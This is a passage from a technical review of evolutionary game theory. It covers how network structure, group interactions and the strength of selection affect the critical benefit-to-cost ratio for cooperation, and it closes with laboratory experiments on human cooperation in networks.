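Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to how quickly cooperators can take over. The average time a cooperator needs to take over a snapshot is about N/2 times the average coalescence time, and coalescence times are shorter on average on scale-free networks. Cooperators there can form clusters before the edges change, and in sparse networks this outweighs their lower chance of eventually taking over. The difference in speed shrinks in denser snapshots.

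Their theory is approximate because it assumes that cooperators are randomly scattered at the start of each snapshot. It reproduces the pattern seen in simulations, which also appeared in records of real contacts. At a conference with 113 attendees, networks built from 30-minute windows favoured cooperation more than regular networks with the same number of edges, while those built from six-hour windows favoured it less.

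### Groups instead of pairs

Many groups are more than a set of pairs. A hypergraph represents them with hyperedges, each of which joins any number of individuals. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, extend pair approximation to large populations where everyone belongs to k groups of ℓ members. In each group, a cooperator pays c and gives b to each of the other members. Under death-birth updating, cooperation succeeds if

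b/c > k,

whatever the size of the groups. As on ordinary graphs, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating co-player in its other k − 1 groups than a defector has.

Sheng and colleagues treat this result as a consistency check, because the game is equivalent to a set of donation games between pairs. If everyone belongs to three groups of three, b/c must exceed 3. Each time a cooperator bears the cost c, two people each receive b, so the total benefit must exceed six times the cost, as on a graph where everyone has six neighbours.

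Public goods games on hypergraphs can be nonlinear, for example when each additional contributor adds more to the pool than the one before. Here b is the amount the first contributor adds to its group, and each further contributor adds s times as much as the previous one. If each individual belongs to three groups of three, the approximate threshold for ρC > 1/N is 2.25 at s = 1, 1.55 at s = 1.5 and 3.44 at s = 0.5. The value at s = 1 follows from the simpler rule. A contributor gets back a third of b, so its net cost is c − b/3 and it gives b/3 to each partner. The ratio of this benefit to the net cost must exceed k, which gives b/c > 3k/(k+1), or 2.25 at k = 3.

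The method also covers cases in which people adopt a behaviour only when several members of a group already have it. This changes the neutral process more than one-way ties or changing networks do, because an individual who responds to a whole group does not copy a single parent. There is then no single line of descent to trace back, and according to Sheng and colleagues, existing coalescent methods do not apply.

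## How weak selection must be

The critical ratios for the donation game are exact only in the limit δ → 0. Real behaviour has a nonzero effect on reproduction or imitation, so a critical ratio is useful only if it is still nearly right at some small, nonzero δ. How small δ must be depends on the population size, the graph and the game. For some games, the reason selection is weak also matters.

### Low stakes or similar strategies

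Selection between two strategies can be weak because the game has little effect on fitness, or because the strategies barely differ, as when one type cooperates 50% of the time and the other 51%. In the second case, each act can still have large consequences. Geoff Wild and Arne Traulsen compared the two cases in *The different limits of weak selection and the evolutionary dynamics of finite populations* (2007). The parameter δ measures how much the game affects fitness, so a small δ describes the first case, whereas inclusive fitness theory usually assumes similar strategies.

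Take a general game in which A earns a against A and b against B, while B earns c against A and d against B. Residents play A with probability x, and mutants play it with probability x + ε. To first order in ε, a mutant pays a cost of

ε[(c − a)x + (d − b)(1 − x)]

in each encounter and gives its partner a benefit of

ε[(a − b)x + (c − d)(1 − x)].

When two mutants meet, synergy adds a term proportional to ε², which is negligible for small ε. Any game between similar strategies can therefore be treated as a donation game whose cost and benefit depend on x. In the donation game, the cost and benefit are ε times their usual values at every x, so the critical ratio is the same whether selection is weak because payoffs have little effect on fitness or because the strategies are similar.

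The two meanings of weak selection lead to different conclusions for the coordination game with a = 2.8, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 2. In a population that plays A with probability x, switching to a slightly higher probability x + ε has a cost of (2 − 3.8x)ε and a benefit of (3.8x − 1)ε. On the Petersen graph under death-birth updating, selection favours this increase if the benefit exceeds six times the cost, which requires x to be above 0.489. On the complete graph of ten nodes, x must be above 0.559. Below the threshold on each graph, selection favours a small decrease instead. With low stakes and pure strategies, however, selection on the complete graph opposes both a lone A among Bs and a lone B among As.

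### Which limit comes first

Chen's 2013 theorem holds the graph fixed and lets δ go to zero, but someone applying it has a fixed δ and often a very large N. Sample and Allen (2016) showed in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory* that, in an unstructured population, the answer can depend on whether N goes to infinity before or after δ goes to zero.

Their simplest example is a mutant whose fitness is always 1 + s, compared with 1 for everyone else. Its fixation probability is

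ρ = [1 − 1/(1+s)] / [1 − (1+s)^(−N)].

If s shrinks first, ρ is about 1/N + s/2 in a large population. If N grows first, ρ is about s for positive s and zero otherwise. With s = 0.01 and N = 10, the exact value is 0.1045, and the first formula gives 0.105. With N = 10,000, the exact value is 0.0099, almost twice the 0.0051 from the first formula. In a large population, an advantageous type that survives its early period is almost sure to take over.

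The donation game on a large regular graph behaves the same way, with δ(b/k − c) in place of s. The 2006 diffusion approximation gives Nρ_C ≈ S/(1 − e^(−S)) for a single cooperator, where S = Nδ(b/k − c). The first-order formula gives 1 + S/2.

| S | N × ρC, diffusion | N × ρC, first order |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0005 | −4 |
| −2 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 |

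The first-order formula always shows correctly whether a cooperator's fixation probability, ρC, is above or below the neutral value of 1/N. It estimates the probability itself well only while |S| is well below 1. For a population the size of the Framingham network, with 5,253 people, that means a δ below roughly 0.0002 when b/k − c is about 1. For large populations, the critical ratio is therefore much more reliable than the estimated fixation probability.

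In other games, the order in which δ shrinks and N grows can matter. Sample and Allen found that it does not affect the comparison of ρA with ρB. In either order, apart from borderline cases, ρA > ρB if a + b > c + d. The order does affect the comparison of ρA with 1/N. If δ shrinks first, the condition for ρA > 1/N is a + 2b > c + 2d, which is the one-third law. If N grows first, A needs both b > d and a + b ≥ c + d, again apart from borderline cases. The condition b > d arises because a lone A in a huge population meets almost only B and must do well against it to survive.

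In the earlier example of tit-for-tat against "always defect", an average of more than three rounds per pair was enough in a very large population under the one-third law. But if N grows first, no number of rounds is enough. A lone tit-for-tat player always loses the first round to defectors and never makes it up, so b stays less than d.

### Between 1/N and 1

Comparing three time scales shows what happens on a graph at intermediate strengths of selection. Cox and Durrett did this in *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, for lattices of three or more dimensions with opposite faces joined. In a cube of N = 100 × 100 × 100 individuals, a line of descent takes on the order of 100², or 10,000, generations to spread over the cube, where a generation is the time in which each individual dies once on average. Two lines from random places take on the order of N, or a million, generations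 to meet, and drift needs about as long to make the population uniform. Selection of strength δ needs about 1/δ generations to change the share of cooperators noticeably.

If δ is far below 10⁻⁶, drift fixes one type before selection has a visible effect. If δ is well between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, selection acts faster than drift but more slowly than types spread over the cube, so each type's share is nearly the same everywhere and follows a smooth, predictable curve over time. If δ is far above 10⁻⁴ but still small, selection changes a neighbourhood before types from distant parts of the cube can reach it, so the share can vary from place to place and follows a reaction-diffusion equation like the one on the infinite lattice.

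In both of the faster ranges, cooperators in the donation game increase under death-birth updating if b/c > k, as on the infinite lattice.

Chen (2021), in *The replicator equation in stochastic spatial evolutionary games*, proved a similar result for other graphs, including large random regular graphs with k of at least 3. If δ is far above 1/N and far below 1, the cooperators' share x follows

dx/dt = δ × [(k−2)/(k−1)] × (b/k − c) × x(1−x),

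with t in generations. For k = 3, b = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.001, cooperators grow from 10% to 90% of the population in about 26,000 generations. In a population of a million, drift alone would need on the order of a million generations to move the share as far.

The argument behind the first-order formula for ρC requires that selection barely alter the time spent in each arrangement. It does not work in this range, where selection alters the whole course of events, so Chen instead followed pairs of lines of descent that start a few steps apart. Over the time in which x changes, two such lines either meet almost at once or stay apart for far longer. Neighbours are therefore as alike as they would be under neutral drift at the current value of x. The pair approximation used in 2006 relied on this without proof.

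Ohtsuki and Nowak conjectured that their replicator equation, derived by pair approximation, also holds on many non-regular graphs if the average degree replaces k. Chen proved that an equation of the same form holds as long as no node has a disproportionate reproductive value, but its constants depend on the graph, and the average degree may not determine them.

Chen's theorem gives no useful result for large square lattices with opposite edges joined. On these lattices, lines of descent from nearby places nearly always meet before they can spread, and the theorem's conditions allow only selection so weak that it has no effect in the limit. Chen's 2013 theorem covers any given square lattice as δ → 0, but there is no proof for selection strengths between 1/N and 1 on this graph, the one researchers have simulated most often.

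| Strength of selection on a large graph | How the population changes | Does b/c > k decide for the donation game under death-birth updating? |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 1/N | Almost by drift alone | Yes, on any regular graph, but the effect is tiny |
| About 1/N | Drift and selection matter equally | Yes, on large random regular graphs |
| Between 1/N and 1 | Along a predictable curve | Yes, on large random regular graphs and on lattices of three or more dimensions |
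| Fixed, however large N is | No general description | Not in general |

### Games in which the range matters

The donation game keeps its threshold throughout because the cooperators' advantage, b/k − c, is the same whatever their share of the population. In a coordination game, A's advantage changes sign at a tipping point. An example is the game with a = 2.8 on a large random graph where each node has three neighbours. For very small δ, the condition with σ = 2 favours A, so A is the more common strategy in the long run if mutations are rare. For δ between 1/N and 1, pair approximation puts the tipping point at 38% A. A population that starts with 30% A then almost surely loses it, and one that starts with 45% ends up all A.

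On the three-dimensional torus, the outcome depends on σ again when selection is stronger. If δ is large enough for the shares of A and B to differ between regions, each strategy can dominate some regions, and the movement of the border between them decides the outcome. Cox and Durrett's results imply that A's regions expand exactly when σa + b > c + σd. For six neighbours σ is 1.4, so A expands at a = 2.8.

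If each strategy does better when rare, the population does not reach fixation in any reasonable time. Cox and Durrett proved that on a torus with sides of length L, the two types stay close to a fixed mixture for a very long time. In three dimensions, if δ shrinks like 1/L, the mixture lasts for a time of at least exp(cL^1.5) for some constant c > 0. The population still eventually becomes uniform, so ρA and ρB exist.

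With three or more strategies, the condition for a strategy to be more common than average is linear in the payoffs when δ is very small, but quadratic for some three-strategy games on infinite lattices. Cox and Durrett concluded that the two formulas apply to different strengths of selection. For δ between 1/N and N^(−2/d), where d is the number of dimensions, they could recover the linear formula by adding mutation that is rare but still much faster than selection. Mutation then keeps all strategies close to equal shares, so the outcome depends only on the direction in which selection changes the shares from there.

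### Accuracy at a fixed strength

The ten-node cycle is small enough that we can calculate exactly how the threshold changes as δ grows. The formula for ρ as a sum of products still applies, with the exact probabilities of gaining and losing a cooperator replacing their first-order approximations. For c = 1 and averaged payoffs, it gives the critical ratios under death-birth updating.

| δ | b/c needed for ρC > 1/N | b/c needed for ρC > ρD |
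|---|---|---|
| Limit δ → 0 | 2.667 | 2.667 |
| 0.02 | 2.675 | 2.667 |
| 0.2 | 2.77 | 2.69 |
| 0.5 | 3.12 | 2.80 |

At δ = 0.2, a cooperator with no cooperating neighbours loses a fifth of its fitness, but the threshold moves by only about 4%. The two criteria, which agree for the donation game under weak selection, no longer agree. The direction of selection can also reverse as δ increases. At b/c = 2.75, cooperators replace defectors more readily than defectors replace cooperators when δ = 0.2, but less readily when δ = 0.5.

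Most of the increase comes from the lone cooperator. The ratio of its chance of dying out in the next change to its chance of spreading to a neighbour is 1 + δc/[2(1 − δc)], which grows faster and faster as δc approaches 1. At δc = 1 a lone cooperator has zero fitness and cannot spread, whatever b is.

In a very long cycle these early difficulties no longer affect the threshold. A block of at least three cooperators gains a member with probability (1 + δL)/(2 + δL) when a defector at its edge dies, where L = b/2 − c. It loses one with probability (1 + δb/2)/[2 + δ(3b/2 − c)] when a cooperator at its edge dies. For every δ below 1/c, the first probability is larger than the second exactly when L is positive. In that case the early stages reduce the fixation probability by some constant factor, but it still exceeds 1/N once N is large enough. On long cycles, b/c > 2 is therefore the right condition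 at any strength of selection that leaves all fitnesses positive.

For less tidy graphs, the evidence comes from simulations. Those of Taylor and colleagues in 2007 and Allen and colleagues in 2017 agreed with the weak-selection thresholds. In the 2017 simulations, cooperating reduced fitness by 2.5% in populations of 100, which is 2.5 times 1/N. The formula therefore held even though selection was not negligible relative to drift.

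Bhaumik and Masuda (2026) compared two selection strengths directly in *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*. In their model, each individual belongs to two networks, playing the donation game on one and holding one of two opinions on the other. The opinions give payoffs of r and 1, regardless of the neighbours' opinions. The sum of an individual's payoffs from the two networks determines how readily its strategy and its opinion spread.

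Such coupling can make cooperation easier. On two rings of ten, with the starting positions that Bhaumik and Masuda chose, an opinion with r = 2 lowers the critical ratio from 2.67 to 2.57.

Simulations of the process on the rings and on random networks of 15 and 100 individuals gave thresholds that agreed well with the theory at δ = 0.02. At δ = 0.2 the thresholds deviated considerably, although coupling still helped cooperators. The exact results for the single ten-node ring suggest that the donation game alone would not cause such a large error on so small a graph. The opinion adds its own payoff, so fitness differences are larger than the game by itself would produce.

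Stronger selection can change the kind of outcome as well as the threshold. On Wang and colleagues' 100 × 100 lattice, it replaced a quick takeover by one type with long coexistence of cooperators and defectors. The share of cooperators is then a more useful measure than the fixation probability, and a critical ratio based on fixation gives little information about that share.

### Strong selection

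A general formula for fixation probabilities without weak selection is unlikely. Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak proved in *Computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics* (2015) that finding these probabilities on arbitrary graphs is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a power of the input size. Computer scientists widely believe that the hardest problems in this class need a running time that grows faster than any power. Under weak selection, finding the probabilities takes order N⁴ operations, because the calculation only needs to consider pairs of nodes. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so exact solutions are still possible on special graphs such as the cycle.

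Results for weak selection do not reliably extend to stronger selection. The reversal on the ten-node cycle occurs in a narrow range of b/c, but such reversals are common in games with more strategies. The most abundant strategy at one strength of selection can be the least abundant at another, and in randomly drawn games the probability of this rises rapidly with the number of strategies.

It is easier to design a graph on which cooperation succeeds at a chosen selection strength. Cooperation already does so on the 2017 graphs with pairs joined by very heavy ties, under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs. In a pair with one cooperator and one defector, the survivor's offspring replaces whichever dies first, so each type wins half the time whatever the payoffs. An outsider's offspring must compete against the surviving partner's to enter a pair. Members of cooperator pairs earn about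 b − c and members of defector pairs earn about nothing, so a cooperator's offspring enters a defector pair with a chance proportional to 1 + δ(b − c), and a defector's offspring enters a cooperator pair with a chance proportional to 1/[1 + δ(b − c)].

Cooperator pairs therefore displace defector pairs [1 + δ(b − c)]² times as often as the reverse. This factor exceeds 1 whenever b > c, for any δ that keeps fitnesses positive. In a population of ten with b = 1.5, c = 1 and δ = 0.5, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.20 in the limit of very heavy ties, twice its probability under neutral drift.

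Chowdhury's protected groups for birth-death updating also work under strong selection. On the path of six nodes, very unequal weights bring the threshold close to 1 at any fixed δ that keeps all fitnesses positive. On the smaller networks, however, the thresholds change with δ because a cooperator has to win contests inside a shared group or a pair. Selection at a fixed strength can eliminate the advantage there.

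Svoboda and Chatterjee (2025), in *Promoters of cooperation in evolutionary games*, proved that for every selection strength δ and every b/c above 1, some network promotes cooperation. By their account, earlier results covered ratios as low as 1.5 under weak selection, and the range from 1 to 2 was open for medium and strong selection. Each of their networks works for a range of values around the chosen b/c and δ. In simulations, small versions of these networks outperformed well-studied structures.

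The critical benefit-to-cost ratio has a limit of 1.5 for many joined stars with equally weighted edges. On weighted graphs, heavy ties between partners can bring it close to 1 under weak selection. That argument needs averaged payoffs, because with accumulated payoffs a heavy tie would also multiply what partners earn from each other. Svoboda and Chatterjee, according to Chowdhury, use death-birth updating with accumulated payoffs, fitness that depends exponentially on payoff, and graphs that grow. Their theorem therefore adds the freedom to fix δ first, under a convention that gives well-connected individuals much larger payoffs.

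These results show what is possible on a network chosen to suit known values of b/c and δ. The rule b/c > k instead describes what happens on a given network.

### Experiments with people

That claim can be tested in a laboratory, where participants play for money with fixed neighbours on a computer network. The experiments disagree.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, recruited 1,229 people. They put 625 on a square lattice with four neighbours each and the other 604 on a network where some people had many more neighbours than others. In each round, each person chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. A cooperator earned 7 from each cooperating neighbour, a defector earned 10, and nobody earned anything from a defector. Cooperation reached the same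 level on both networks, comparable to the level in smaller networks and unstructured groups.

Whether the theory predicts otherwise depends on the update rule. The translation through σ turns these payoffs into a donation game with a cost of 1.5 and a benefit of 8.5, a ratio of 5.67. For 625 people with four neighbours each, the critical ratio is 4.04 under death-birth updating and 6.08 under imitation. Weak selection would therefore favour cooperators under death-birth updating and defectors under imitation.

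Rand, Nowak, Fowler and Christakis (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, tested the condition b/c > k directly. They varied the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours, and compared fixed networks with groups whose players they reshuffled at random. Cooperation stayed high and stable on fixed networks with b/c above k, but decayed when b/c was at or below k or when players were reshuffled. They suggested that this also helps explain why earlier experiments had found no benefit from a fixed network. For the 2012 lattice, that explanation works if people follow something like imitation updating, but not if they follow death-birth updating.

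The agreement with b/c > k is striking because the rule came from a model of reproduction, but other mechanisms predict a similar pattern. People who keep the same neighbours can reward cooperation and stop cooperating with defectors. Reshuffling prevents this as well as breaking up the clusters. Each person's choice is also a larger share of what a neighbour sees when k is small, so this kind of reciprocity should work better then.

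The 2012 experiment also suggests reciprocity. Participants were more likely to cooperate if many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round, and if they had done so themselves. Their neighbours' earnings did not seem to affect their decisions. In the model, selection acts only through payoffs. If people ignore what others earn, δ is effectively zero for the spread of strategies, and there is no selection for the network structure to influence.

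Experimental sessions start with many cooperators scattered at random and last for a limited number of rounds, whereas ρC describes a single initial cooperator and unlimited time. Scattered cooperators are at a disadvantage until clusters form, so cooperation should decline early in the model even when b/c is above the threshold. Participants also choose simultaneously, and Lehmann and colleagues found that cooperation cannot succeed on a long ring if everyone updates at once.

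In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen and colleagues measured how players on a lattice updated their strategies, and found that players also changed strategy spontaneously, more often than many models assume. In the theory, such changes count as mutations. If one choice in five is made at random, with equal chances for the two strategies, the critical ratio on a long ring under death-birth updating rises from 2 to 4.
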